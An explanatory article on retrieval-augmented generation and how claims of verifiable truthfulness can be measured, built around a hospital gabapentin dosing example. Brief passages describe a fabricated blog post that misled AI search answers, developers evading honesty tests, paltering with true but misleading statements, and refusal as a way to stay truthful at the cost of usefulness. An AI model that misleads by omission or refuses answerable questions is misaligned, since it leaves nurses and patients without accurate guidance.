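# Retrieval-augmented generation and verifiable truthfulness

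## How a retrieval-augmented system produces an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages that a search step has just fetched, instead of relying on its training alone. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term. RAG is now the usual way to answer questions about text that was not in a model's training data, such as a company's files or this week's news. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that further training, the obvious alternative, often fails because it can degrade the model's existing abilities and because customers cannot do it without access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Replacing a document is easy by comparison, and a person can read it.

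The corpus is the collection of documents that the system can search. The retriever selects passages from the corpus for a question, and the generator, a language model, writes the answer. The context is all the text available to the generator as it writes, including the selected passages.

Suppose a hospital ward has a medicines assistant whose corpus holds 10,000 entries from a formulary, the hospital's list of drugs with their doses and warnings. A nurse asks it for the maximum daily dose of gabapentin, a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain, for a patient with failing kidneys. The patient's creatinine clearance, a measure of how fast the kidneys filter the blood, is 20 ml/min. According to AWTTC's *Gabapentin and pregabalin prescribing in adults with renal impairment*, an audit template for the Welsh health service, the kidneys eliminate almost all of the drug, so in a patient like this one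 it builds up and can cause drowsiness, confusion and hallucinations. The dosing table of the Texas Vendor Drug Program, a state programme, has a ceiling of 3,600 mg a day for patients with a clearance of 60 or more, 1,400 mg between 30 and 59, and 700 mg between 15 and 29, so the right answer for this patient is 700 mg.

### From entries to passages

Before the nurse types a question, software has split the formulary's 10,000 entries into passages called chunks. A short passage about one thing is easier to match to a question than a long entry about twenty, and the model's context can hold only a limited amount of text. *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury* (Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues, 2026) describes a real assistant of this kind, built from LiverTox, a US government reference on drugs that harm the liver. Splitting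 its 1,343 drug monographs produced 8,759 chunks. At the same rate, the nurse's formulary would produce about 65,000.

The crudest way to split a document into chunks is to cut it after a fixed length. OpenAI's guide *Retrieval* describes a commercial search service whose chunks are 800 tokens long by default (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each chunk repeats the last 400 tokens of the one before it.

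Splitting a document into passages can lead to a false answer. Suppose gabapentin's entry opens with the usual maximum of 3,600 mg and gives the table of doses for reduced kidney function a page later. If the split falls between them, one passage gives the general rule without mentioning an exception, and the other has a row of clearances and doses without the drug's name. Some exceptions are very short. In Liverpool HIV Drug Interactions' *Selected non-HIV drugs requiring dosage adjustment in renal impairment* (2025), the limit for tramadol, an opioid painkiller, is a single row: 200 mg a day below 30 ml/min.

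Overlapping the chunks can reduce the loss of context at boundaries, since a sentence near a boundary gets a second chance to appear beside its neighbours. A system can also search small passages but give the language model the larger passage around each hit, which is one of three methods in *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026). Anthropic's post *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* (2024) describes another approach, in which a language model writes a short note placing each chunk in its document and the system stores the note with the chunk. The post gives the example of a line about revenue growing by 3% that doesn't include the company's name or the quarter.

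*A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (2026) compared ways of splitting documents across several domains and found that splits that follow the content lead to better retrieval than splits at a fixed length. With fixed-length splits, the top result was relevant in only 2–3% of searches, though a language model judged the relevance.

An entry that stays intact when the text is split can still be wrong because it is out of date. The US drug regulator, the FDA (2016), ordered new labels for metformin, a diabetes drug, so that more patients with reduced kidney function could take it. The earlier labels strongly advised against the drug in some of those patients. If a formulary still holds the old entry, the retriever can return a passage that is clear and relevant but superseded, because an ordinary search does not check dates unless someone has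 built a filter for them. Deleting the entry may not take effect immediately. OpenAI warns that its search results can include content from a removed file for a short period.

### Finding the right ones

The software builds two kinds of index over the passages. The older kind works on words, and its standard scoring rule is BM25. A passage scores higher the more often it contains the query's words, though each repetition adds less, and the score is adjusted for passage length. Rare words count for more than common ones, so "gabapentin", which occurs in a small fraction of the formulary's passages, counts for much more than "dose", which occurs in nearly all of them. BM25 is good at matching exact strings. Anthropic gives the example of a support query about error code "TS-999", for which a search by meaning might return pages on error codes in general. BM25 handles paraphrase poorly. If the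 nurse types "kidney failure" and the tables use "renal impairment", it finds no match on those words.

The second index finds passages that match the query in meaning, even if they use different words. It relies on an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers, typically a few hundred or more) and is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The system embeds every passage once, embeds each query when it arrives, and retrieves the passages whose vectors are nearest to the query's. OpenAI illustrates this with the query "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 65% on similarity of meaning despite sharing no words with the query, while a sentence about eating a moon cake scores 28%, although it shares the most words of any example.

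A computer can quickly compare the query with all 65,000 vectors. For tens of millions of vectors, engineers use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines only a small part of the collection and occasionally misses a passage that belongs in the results.

Searching by similarity of meaning also retrieves passages that are close to the question but don't answer it. Horizant is an extended-release relative of gabapentin, and the Texas Vendor Drug Program's table for it uses the same kidney-function bands. For one of its uses, the dose at a clearance of 15–29 is 300 mg a day. That passage resembles the nurse's question in almost every respect, but the dose is wrong for her patient.

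Neither index is better for every task. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their embedding retriever with BM25, the share of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 44.0% to 31.8%, but accuracy on a fact-checking task full of proper names rose slightly. Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the rankings. A common rule, reciprocal rank fusion, gives a passage 1/(60 + *r*) points for rank *r* in each list and adds the points. The 60 is adjustable, and is the default in OGX's *Vector Stores Configuration*, the settings page of an open-source toolkit. A passage ranked third on both lists gets 2/63, about 0.032, so it ranks above a passage that is first on one list and missing from the other, which gets 1/61, about 0.016.

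Evidence recall (or recall) and precision measure how well the retriever has done. Recall is the share of the passages needed for the answer that the retriever returned. Precision is the share of the returned passages that are relevant to the question. Suppose the nurse's question needs two passages, the kidney table and a note on which gabapentin products the table covers. If the retriever returns the table and nine irrelevant passages, recall is one half and precision is one tenth.

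Tang and colleagues describe the first search as aimed at recall. A second model, the reranker, then improves precision. Embedding search compares two vectors that the model computed separately. A reranker typically processes the question and a passage together, which is slower but more likely to separate Horizant from plain gabapentin. In Anthropic's tests on code, fiction and scientific papers, the first search fetched 150 chunks and the reranker kept 20. With embeddings alone, 5.7% of the relevant documents were missing from the top 20. Adding explanatory notes to the chunks and a BM25 index reduced this to 2.9%, and adding reranking reduced it to 1.9%. A reranker can still rank a near-miss first, and it cannot recover a passage that the first search didn't fetch.

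The retrieved chunks must then fit in the context passed to the generator. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (Oche, Folashade and colleagues, 2025) gives three to five chunks as typical, while OpenAI's file-search tool passes on up to 20 by default. OGX cuts the context off at 4,000 tokens by default, which five 800-token chunks would fill. If the kidney table ranks sixth, the generator never receives it, and the five passages above it may well include the general rule of 3,600 mg. Sending everything would not help much, because models make poorer use of a long context and tend to overlook material in the middle of it.

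### Writing the answer

The system now joins an instruction, the remaining passages with their labels, and the nurse's question into a single text, in that order. The instruction might be to answer only from the passages provided. The generator continues this text one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given everything so far, and the software picks one of the likely ones.

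The generator produces "700" because the passage makes that figure likely, not by copying it from the passage. Its training makes other figures likely too. The ordinary maximum of 3,600 mg presumably appears far more often in training text than the limits for people with failing kidneys do. The generator can therefore insert a figure learned in training into a sentence that otherwise follows the passage closely.

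The same question can also get different answers when it is repeated. In the summer of 2025, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (*User Beware*, 2026) asked six freely available assistants for antibiotic doses for three hypothetical patients with kidney injury, then repeated the prompts in fresh browser sessions. The daily dose that ChatGPT recommended varied between repeats by an average of 469%, measured against the lowest dose. The variation was 50% for OpenEvidence, a product for clinicians that cited sources in every answer. The study does not separate variation in how each assistant wrote its answer from variation in what it looked up, so token sampling may explain only part of the difference.

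In the last step, citation, the generator writes a passage's label after a sentence, and the software turns the label into a link. Because the label is generated text, the nurse may follow the link and not find the figure there. A citation to the Horizant table would look just as good as a citation to the right one. Hambrick and colleagues found a case in which ChatGPT cited a real source but attributed the reference wrongly, and of the three sources from Google's Gemini that they could trace, one did not exist. Even when a cited passage supports the sentence, the passage itself may be false.

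### The design of 2020

Present-day systems inherit most of these stages from Lewis and colleagues, but the original design joined the retriever and the generator much more tightly. Its corpus was a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, in 21 million passages of 100 words. The retriever had two encoders, one turning passages into vectors and one turning questions into vectors. The generator was BART, a model with 400 million parameters. The design tied the two together in one formula for the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x*:

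$$p(y\mid x)\;\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p_\eta(z\mid x)\;p_\theta(y\mid x,z)$$

Here *z* is a passage, and η and θ are the parameters of the retriever and the generator. In words: for each of the *k* best passages, take the probability that the retriever assigns to the passage, multiply it by the probability that the generator would write this answer given the question and that passage alone, and add up the products. The sign is "approximately equal" because the sum leaves out every passage below the top *k*. The retriever's probability grows with the match between the two vectors:

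$$p_\eta(z\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\mathbf{d}(z)^{\top}\mathbf{q}(x)\big)$$

where **d**(*z*) is the vector of the passage and **q**(*x*) the vector of the question.

Suppose the retriever returns three passages for the nurse: the gabapentin kidney table with probability 0.6, the Horizant table with 0.3 and a general entry with 0.1. Suppose the generator would write "700 mg" with probability 0.9 from the first, 0.1 from the second and 0.2 from the third. The total probability of "700 mg" is then 0.54 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.59. If the probabilities for "300 mg" are 0.05, 0.8 and 0.1, its total is 0.03 + 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.28. The Horizant table, a near miss, raises the probability of the wrong dose, but only in proportion to the weight the retriever gave it.

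This version, RAG-Sequence, assumes that one passage accounts for the whole answer. A second version, RAG-Token, takes the sum afresh for each token *y<sub>i</sub>*, so that one answer can draw on several passages:

$$p(y\mid x)\;\approx\;\prod_{i}\;\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p_\eta(z\mid x)\;p_\theta(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

Training adjusted the retriever and the generator to make the correct answers in a set of examples more probable. These examples did not mark which passage was the right one, but if a passage made the correct answer more likely, training raised that passage's score for the question. Lewis and colleagues trained only the question encoder and the generator. They kept the passage encoder fixed because re-embedding 21 million passages after each change would have taken a lot of computation. Earlier, the retriever had been trained on examples that did mark the right passages.

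The system correctly answered 44.5% of the test questions in Natural Questions, while T5, an 11-billion-parameter model that relied on its weights alone, answered 34.5%. Lewis and colleagues also tested the effect of outdated entries. They listed 82 world leader positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one. With an index from the same year as the leaders, it answered correctly for 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the 2016 index, it answered correctly for 4% of the 2018 leaders.

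Even with retrieval, the generator sometimes used what it had memorized in training. When no retrieved passage contained the answer to a Natural Questions item, the system was still right 11.8% of the time. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the passages, but Lewis and colleagues also found a clear case of memory. When the system wrote the titles of two Hemingway novels, the passages influenced the first word of each title but had little effect on the rest. BART could complete the same titles without any passages.

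### Systems of 2025 and 2026

Today the generator is usually a general-purpose language model that was not trained together with the retriever, and the two often come from different companies. According to Tang and colleagues, the default is to place all the passages one after another in the prompt. The system no longer sums over passages or uses the retriever's probabilities to weight them. The Horizant table had a weight of 0.3 in the worked example, but in a present-day prompt its influence on the answer depends on the generator.

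Early systems typically searched once, using the question as written. In what researchers call agentic RAG, the model chooses whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. OpenAI's *File search* gives the model the first of these choices, since the model decides whether to call the search tool. For the nurse's question, an agentic model might look up gabapentin, find only the general dose, and search again for "gabapentin renal impairment".

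Searching again can improve an answer when the first search misses the relevant document. *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026) compared repeated searching with a single round on 120 questions. On 18 of them (15%), the document containing the answer reached the context only after the first round, and repeated searching led to clearly better scores on those questions. In one case, the model retrieved nothing useful in three attempts, then put the date back into its query and found the right passage on the fourth. In other cases, repeated searching led the model to plausible but wrong evidence.

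Letting the model control retrieval adds errors that the fixed pipeline could not make. The model can skip the search because the question looks familiar, and Tang and colleagues warn that models are poor at recognizing the limits of their own knowledge. It can also stop searching too early. Giving the model control also adds time and expense. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) finds that the cost of agentic retrieval depends on the number of reasoning steps and tokens, while the cost of a standard search depends mainly on the size of the corpus.

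The corpus may no longer be a fixed collection. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes systems that route each query to a suitable source, such as internal documents for company matters and the web for current events. A medicines assistant with web access could search the web for any question its formulary did not settle. The results might include the Texas table, the Welsh audit template and a pre-2016 page on metformin. The hospital can correct its own 10,000 entries but not the web, where a page can change after the assistant reads it and before the nurse follows the link.

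## What a claim of verifiable truthfulness says and what it rests on

Before a hospital uses the medicines assistant on its wards, it will want assurance that the answers are true, preferably without relying on the vendor's word. A claim about a system is verifiable if someone other than its developer can check it. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) describe what such a check might involve for AI systems that make statements in ordinary language. They had models like GPT-3 in mind, but their definitions also apply to retrieval systems with little change.

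### Truthful and honest

Evans and colleagues call a system honest if it states only what it believes, and truthful if what it states is true. For every statement *S*:

$$\text{Honest:}\quad \text{states}(S)\Rightarrow\text{believes}(S)$$

$$\text{Truthful:}\quad \text{states}(S)\Rightarrow\text{true}(S)$$

A system that makes many statements will almost certainly get some wrong, so they also count a system as truthful if it rarely states falsehoods. Suppose the formulary gives the gabapentin limit for the nurse's patient as 1,400 mg, twice the correct maximum, and the assistant repeats the figure. If the assistant believes anything, it presumably believes the formulary, so its answer is honest but false.

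Under a truthfulness standard, evaluators would judge a system's statements rather than its beliefs. Testing for honesty would require knowing what the system believes, and it is unclear whether language models have beliefs in any useful sense. A developer who wanted to get away with falsehoods could also evade an honesty test by building a system whose workings nobody can interpret. And a system rewarded in training for making a false statement could come to believe it, in which case it would still count as honest.

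Evans and colleagues also describe a company spokesperson who tells the public something she believes but her colleagues know to be false. She hasn't lied, though one might say the company has. The generator in a retrieval system is often in a similar position. It repeats what the retrieved passages contain, while the people who maintain the corpus may already know that one passage is out of date. An evaluator who looks only at the statement doesn't have to work out which part of the system had the correct information.

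A system that never answers is perfectly truthful and honest, so Evans and colleagues also want a system to state the truth when asked. A falsehood rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the system answers.

Evans and colleagues aim their standard at negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognized as such. They do so because nobody, including the evaluators, knows every truth, and because it seems unfair to penalise a system for an error that no system could have caught. To decide how likely a statement is to be false, evaluators can use everything known about the matter, including facts that came to light later. To decide whether it was negligent, they consider only the information that the system could easily get or that its developer should have given it. They might then compare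 the system with others built for the same purpose. If almost all of those would have given a more accurate answer or said "I don't know", the statement was negligent. A system's weakness is no excuse, since otherwise a company could escape blame by deploying a weak one.

Under this standard, Evans and colleagues would not call a false answer negligent if it came from a wrong source that there were good reasons to trust. Without such reasons, they would hold the developer or the operator responsible. A formulary that still has the old metformin entry years after the FDA changed the labels would probably not excuse a false answer, because the hospital should have replaced the entry. The patient gets the wrong treatment whether or not the answer was negligent, so a hospital will want to know the rate of all falsehoods as well as the rate of negligent ones.

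### Testing before and after deployment

Evaluators can measure a system's average performance by counting the falsehoods it states on a sample of inputs. If the system states one falsehood per 1,000 inputs, they need thousands of inputs to estimate the rate, and the sample has to resemble the questions people will ask. They may also want to give more weight to severe errors. Evans and colleagues suggest scoring each claim's accuracy from 0 to 1 and counting it as (1 − accuracy)<sup>*a*</sup> of a falsehood. One outright falsehood then counts as much as two claims with an accuracy of 0.5 if *a* = 1, or eight such claims if *a* = 3.

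Worst-case evaluation looks for the inputs that produce the most serious falsehoods, for example by having people or other models try to provoke them. Evans and colleagues doubt that a system could avoid negligent falsehoods on every input, since current models behave erratically on some. They propose the weaker requirement that a system never lie to cover up an earlier mistake. If the nurse questions a dose of 3,600 mg and points out the patient's creatinine clearance, the assistant should withdraw the figure.

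In certification, an evaluator tests the system against a standard before deployment. In adjudication, someone reports a statement made after deployment, and an evaluator decides whether it, or the system as a whole, broke the standard. Certification can prevent harm, but its test questions may differ from those asked on the ward, and a certificate is worth little unless the hospital can tell that it is running the system the certifier tested. Adjudicators work with real questions, but only after a nurse has received a bad answer and noticed it.

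Evans and colleagues discuss retrieval only briefly, as one way to make systems more truthful. They write that taking facts from a textbook or article "shifts much of the problem of truthfulness to the construction of reliable sources", and they think this may be a helpful way to break the problem down. They also warn that a system can avoid falsehoods by refusing every question that its source does not closely cover, but that this makes it correspondingly less useful. For example, if the formulary has no entry for a newly licensed drug, the assistant can stay truthful by declining to answer, but this leaves the nurse without the dosing information they need.

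### Four claims a vendor could make

A vendor who calls the assistant truthful might mean any of four things, which differ in how much they offer the nurse and in who could check them.

| Claim | Who could check it | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations match the source | Any reader with access to the source, or a simple program | The answer and the source document |
| The context supports every statement | The operator, or an auditor with the operator's records | The full context behind each answer |
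| Answers to a declared kind of question are false at most *x*% of the time | An independent tester | Access to the system, a representative sample of questions and the right answers |
| The system never states a falsehood | Nobody could confirm it by testing, but anyone who finds a falsehood can refute it | One counterexample |

A program can check a quotation by comparing two strings of text. An assistant that quotes the general gabapentin entry word for word, including the 3,600 mg, would pass this check.

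Checking support takes more judgement, because a person or a model used as an automated judge has to compare each statement with the passages. The operator can do this while the system is running. *Generate but Verify* (Filice, Haramaty and colleagues, 2025) says that many applications assess whether the passages support an answer and use a fallback if they do not. An outsider usually cannot repeat the check, because only the operator has a record of the context.

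To support a claim about the rate of false answers, the vendor has to declare which questions the claim covers, such as "maximum daily doses for adults of drugs in the formulary". A tester can then put questions to the system and have a pharmacist mark the answers, without seeing inside the system. Statistical methods can also turn results on a calibration set, a set of questions with known outcomes, into a bound on that rate, under assumptions about later questions.

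Of the four claims, the rate claim is the strongest that an outsider could realistically confirm, so it is the most sensible meaning of "verifiably truthful". The claim that the context supports every statement does not imply the rate claim, and a system can satisfy the rate claim while often making statements that its context does not support.

### Supported, true and misleading answers

An answer is faithful if the context supports every claim in it, whether or not the context is true. In early 2026, Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post in which he won a hot-dog-eating championship that he had made up. According to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald, he searched Google a day later for the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs. The AI Overview, the generated answer at the top of the results, put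 him first and cited his win. On this point, the answer was faithful to its source but false. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists ChatGPT and Gemini as having repeated the invented facts too.

*Synchronous Faithfulness Monitoring for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) warns that biased sources can mislead a faithful system, and recommends that the retriever and the language model learn to judge the quality of retrieved passages. That would help with hoaxes, but a generator that overrules a passage it judges to be wrong is no longer faithful to the context, and it will sometimes overrule a correct passage.

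An unfaithful answer can also be true. Suppose the kidney table doesn't fit into the context, and the generator supplies "700 mg" from its training. The dose is correct, but the nurse can't confirm it from the passages. Webb (2026) reports in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that this combination is common. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building models that check AI output, ran factual questions from a public test set through Google and examined 1,609 AI Overviews from early 2026. About 91% answered the question correctly. In 39% of the overviews, the answer was correct and the cited text supported every claim, while 52% answered correctly but made at least one unsupported claim.

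Those figures depend on automated judges, and Oumi checked a small sample of their judgments by hand. Google objects that the test set contains errors and does not resemble real searches. Webb notes that Oumi could not see what text Google's model had received, so text that Google did not cite may have supported some of the "unsupported" claims.

Some researchers use "faithful" more strictly. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also helped produce it. A model trained on text saying that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write the answer without using a retrieved document, then cite one that agrees. That citation is correct but not faithful, and they found that up to 57% of citations in their experiment were of this kind. "Factual" also varies in meaning. *Listen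 to the Context* (2025), a study of answers to climate questions, counts a response as factual if a knowledge base supports it, so an answer that repeats an error in the knowledge base would count as factual.

Finally, a true answer can mislead. If the nurse asks about her patient and the assistant replies that the usual maximum dose of gabapentin is 3,600 mg a day, the statement is true and the formulary supports it. But she may still give five times the right maximum for that patient. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) defines paltering as making technically true statements that intentionally omit key details. The assistant's omission can do harm even if it is unintentional.

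*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) provides some evidence of how much this matters. When researchers limited a model arguing for conspiracy theories to true statements, its effect on belief fell by roughly two-thirds, but it still increased belief by about 8%. Evans and colleagues describe a wider notion, broad truthfulness, that rules out misleading people with true statements, but they set it aside as too vague for a standard. Marking each of a medicines assistant's answers against the question can close part of the gap, because "3,600 mg" then counts as a false answer to a question about this patient.

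### How a false answer comes about

A tester can estimate the rate of false answers directly by asking the system many questions and grading its answers. But developers often have measurements of the system's parts instead, such as the retriever's recall or an audit of the corpus. A short argument connects these measurements to that rate.

Take a question of the declared kind and suppose that the system answers it falsely. Either the context contained the evidence that the answer needed, or it did not. If it did not, the system answered with evidence missing. If it did, the evidence was either wrong or correct. And if the evidence was correct, the answer must have departed from it, since an answer that follows correct and complete evidence is true. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so:

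$$P(\text{false})\le P(\text{missing})\times P(\text{answers}\mid\text{missing})+P(\text{source wrong})+P(\text{departs})$$

P(answers | missing) is the probability that the system answers when evidence is missing. The other probabilities are shares of all questions asked.

Google's AI Overviews have gone wrong in each of these ways. The hot-dog answer had a false source. The Miami Herald article also describes a search for the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The overview gave 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. The three pages it cited did not settle the question, because one had no date, one was inexact, and one gave both years. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the system linked to the organization's website, which correctly lists him as an inductee, but wrote that there was no record of his induction.

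Suppose that for the medicines assistant, evidence is missing for 5% of questions and the assistant answers 20% of those anyway. The relevant entry is wrong for 0.5% of questions, and the answer departs from a correct entry for 3%. Then

$$P(\text{false})\le 0.05\times 0.20+0.005+0.03=0.045$$

Out of 10,000 questions, 500 lack evidence, and the assistant answers 100 of those 500. For another 50 questions, the entry is wrong, and for 300 more, the answer departs from a correct entry. At most 450 answers are false, which is 4.5% of the questions. If the assistant never abstains, it answers all 500 questions that lack evidence, and the bound rises to 8.5%.

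The argument does not assume that the parts fail independently, so the bound can be well above the true rate, mainly because some answers given without evidence are right. Von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) show the size of this effect in *The RAT*. They tested 27 combinations of data set, retriever and language model, recording whether the model had received all the evidence, whether it abstained and whether its answer was correct.

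One data set was HotpotQA, whose questions each need two Wikipedia paragraphs. A retriever that combined keyword search with search by meaning found both paragraphs for only 21% of the questions. The table applies the bound to two of the models and counts every wrong answer a model gave when it had the full evidence as a departure from the source.

| HotpotQA, merged search | Qwen3.5 9B | Apertus 8B |
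|---|---|---|
| Answered when evidence was missing | 54% | 96% |
| Correct when it answered without full evidence | 46% | 26% |
| Bound on false answers | 49% | 86% |
| Measured share of false answers | 30% | 66% |

These models are small, and the scoring required an exact match with the reference answer, so a commercial product would probably do much better. The gap between the bound and the measured share is the more useful result. A developer who wants a tighter figure has to measure how often unsupported answers are right, but a hospital may not want to count lucky guesses about doses in that figure.

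The figures also depend on the denominator. Qwen gave false answers to 30% of all the questions, but it abstained on 37.5% of them, so 47% of the answers it gave were false. The 47% figure is the relevant one for a nurse who has just received an answer.

### What each term has to measure

Evidence is missing if it is absent from the context, even if the retriever found it. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes retrieval failures from packing failures, in which evidence is retrieved but left out of the final context. For example, if a kidney table ranks sixth and only five passages fit, its omission is a packing failure. Recall is the share of needed passages that are retrieved, while P(missing) is the share of questions with missing evidence. If every question needs two passages, 95% recall could leave up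 to 10% of questions without one of them.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested commercial systems on questions that their documents could not answer, and the share answered improperly ranged from 0% to 98% across systems. Abstaining is harder when a question has a false premise. If the nurse asks for the dose of a gabapentin product that does not exist, the assistant has to detect the error instead of looking for a number. *IRB* (2026) found that all the models it tested struggled with such questions.

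The rate of wrong sources has to reflect how often people's questions draw on each source. An audit may find errors in 0.5% of the formulary's entries, but if those errors are concentrated in the kidney tables and nurses mostly ask about kidneys, far more than 0.5% of questions will draw on an incorrect entry.

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) lists several ways an answer can depart from its source: fabricated content, reliance on the model's own knowledge, misinterpretation of the passages and numerical errors. It treats a failure to abstain as a separate kind of error. The medicines assistant would be misinterpreting the passages if it took the dose from the Horizant table when the gabapentin table was also in the context.

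Reducing one term in the bound can change the others. In the systems-level analysis, fetching more passages made it more likely that the evidence reached the context, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number of passages and then declined. Measurements of the parts therefore support the bound only if they all come from the configuration the hospital will use.

### Why recall times data accuracy is not a truthfulness rate

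A vendor with 95% recall and a corpus that is 99.5% accurate might multiply the two (0.95 × 0.995 ≈ 0.945) and advertise a system that is 94.5% truthful. If every question needs one passage, that figure is roughly how often the assistant has a correct passage to work from, not how often it tells the truth.

The product does not account for the generator's errors. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) traced 200 errors of one system to their sources. Retrieval caused 32.5% of them, and in another 31% the generator had the correct evidence but gave a flawed answer. Another 24.5% came from the module that decides whether the system has gathered enough evidence. If the medicines assistant departed from correct entries on 10% of questions instead of 3%, the bound on false answers would rise from 4.5% to 11.5%, but the vendor's 94.5% would not change.

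The product can be too low as well as too high, because it counts every question with missing evidence as if it were answered falsely. If the assistant always abstained when it lacked evidence and never departed from its sources, at most 0.5% of its answers would be false, but the product implies 5.5%.

This treatment of abstention also hides differences between systems. Von Däniken and colleagues found that three models with the same retriever, which searched by meaning, each answered about 24% of the questions in Natural Questions correctly. A product of recall and data accuracy would be the same for all three. But Apertus answered 73% of the questions falsely, Google's Gemma3 50% and Qwen 40%, because they abstained at different rates.

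Multiplying also assumes that the failures are independent. This matters little for recall and data accuracy here, because the chance of finding a correct passage is between 94.5% and 95% however the two are related. The assumption causes more trouble if the vendor tries to correct the result by also multiplying by the generator's accuracy. No single figure works for that, because the generator's accuracy depends on what the retriever found. On HotpotQA, Qwen's answers were right 68% of the time with full evidence and 46% of the time without it. *IRB* also reports a sharp fall in correctness when retrieval fails.

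### Answers with several claims

So far each question has had one figure as its answer. A real reply to the nurse might give the maximum dose, the dosing interval, the starting dose, the side effects to watch for and what to do about dialysis. If a reply makes ten claims, each has a 99% chance of being true, and errors are independent, the chance that the whole reply is free of error is

$$0.99^{10}\approx 0.904$$

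or about 90%. To get the chance up to 95%, each claim would have to be about 99.5% reliable. Errors in one reply may well be related, for instance because several claims come from the same outdated entry. In that case they cluster in fewer replies and the chance of an error-free one is higher, up to 99% if all the errors always occur together. It can't be lower than 90%, because ten risks of 1% add up to at most 10%.

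Oumi found that the cited text supported 67% of the claims in the AI Overviews, which had about three claims each on average. If support for each claim were independent, an overview with three claims would be fully supported about 30% of the time. At least 39% of the overviews were fully supported, partly because unsupported claims tend to occur together and partly because some overviews have fewer than three claims.

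A vendor therefore has to specify whether its rate is per claim or per answer. The same applies to each term in the bound, because a generator that departs from its source in 3% of claims may do so in a much larger share of long answers. Evans and colleagues point out that a developer can improve a per-claim rate by having the system make many obviously true statements. An assistant that began every reply by explaining that gabapentin is a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain would have a lower rate of false claims without getting any more doses right.

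## Audits of the data: how the accuracy of the sources can be certified

The bound on false answers includes a term for wrong sources, which the worked example set at 0.5% of questions. Before a hospital can rely on a number like that, someone has to check the formulary. Data accuracy is certified when a named party works out an upper limit on the error rate of a corpus by a stated procedure and vouches for that limit.

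Checking a random sample of entries against a better authority, such as the manufacturers' approved labels, gives an upper limit on the error rate of the whole formulary. Checking every entry would take far longer. At half an hour per entry, 10,000 entries would take a pharmacist 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

### How many records to check

Suppose the pharmacist draws *n* entries at random and finds no errors. If a share *p* of all entries is wrong, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

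$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in what statisticians call the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 95% confidence, the error rate is below about 0.5% if 600 sampled entries are all correct, and below about 0.1% if 3,000 are. The size of the formulary hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it.

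The 95% confidence level describes the sampling method. If the true error rate were 0.5% or more, at most about 5% of samples of 600 would contain no errors. This guarantee no longer holds if an auditor draws several samples and reports only the one without errors.

One error in 600 entries raises the limit to about 0.8%, and two raise it to about 1.05%. Correcting the errors the pharmacist finds barely changes the limit, which mostly concerns the 9,400 entries she did not check. If she overlooks half of the errors in the entries she checks, finding none in 600 supports a limit of only 1%.

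### What audits of knowledge graphs have found

Much of the research on such audits concerns knowledge graphs, which are databases of short facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Gabapentin, maximum daily dose at a clearance of 15–29, 700 mg". In *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2019) treat a fact as correct if it agrees with the real world, and they ask human checkers to look for evidence in more than one source if possible.

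Gao and colleagues report the accuracy of three knowledge graphs. For two of them, they used samples in which paid workers had already labelled every fact. The sample from YAGO, a general-knowledge graph, was 99% accurate, and the sample from NELL, which covered sports, was 91% accurate. For MOVIE, a graph of 2.65 million facts about films and television, they checked 174 facts and estimated an accuracy of 88%, plus or minus 5 percentage points.

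Between 1% and 12% of the facts in these graphs were wrong, but a formulary that pharmacists maintain could be much more accurate. The margin of 5 percentage points is also far too wide for a hospital that wants to know whether the error rate is below 0.5%.

Much of Gao and colleagues' work is about reducing the time that checks take. Before a checker can verify a fact about Michael Jordan, she has to establish whether it concerns the basketball player or the computer scientist. Gao and colleagues estimate that identifying the subject takes 45 seconds and verifying each fact takes another 25, so checking several facts about the same subject saves time.

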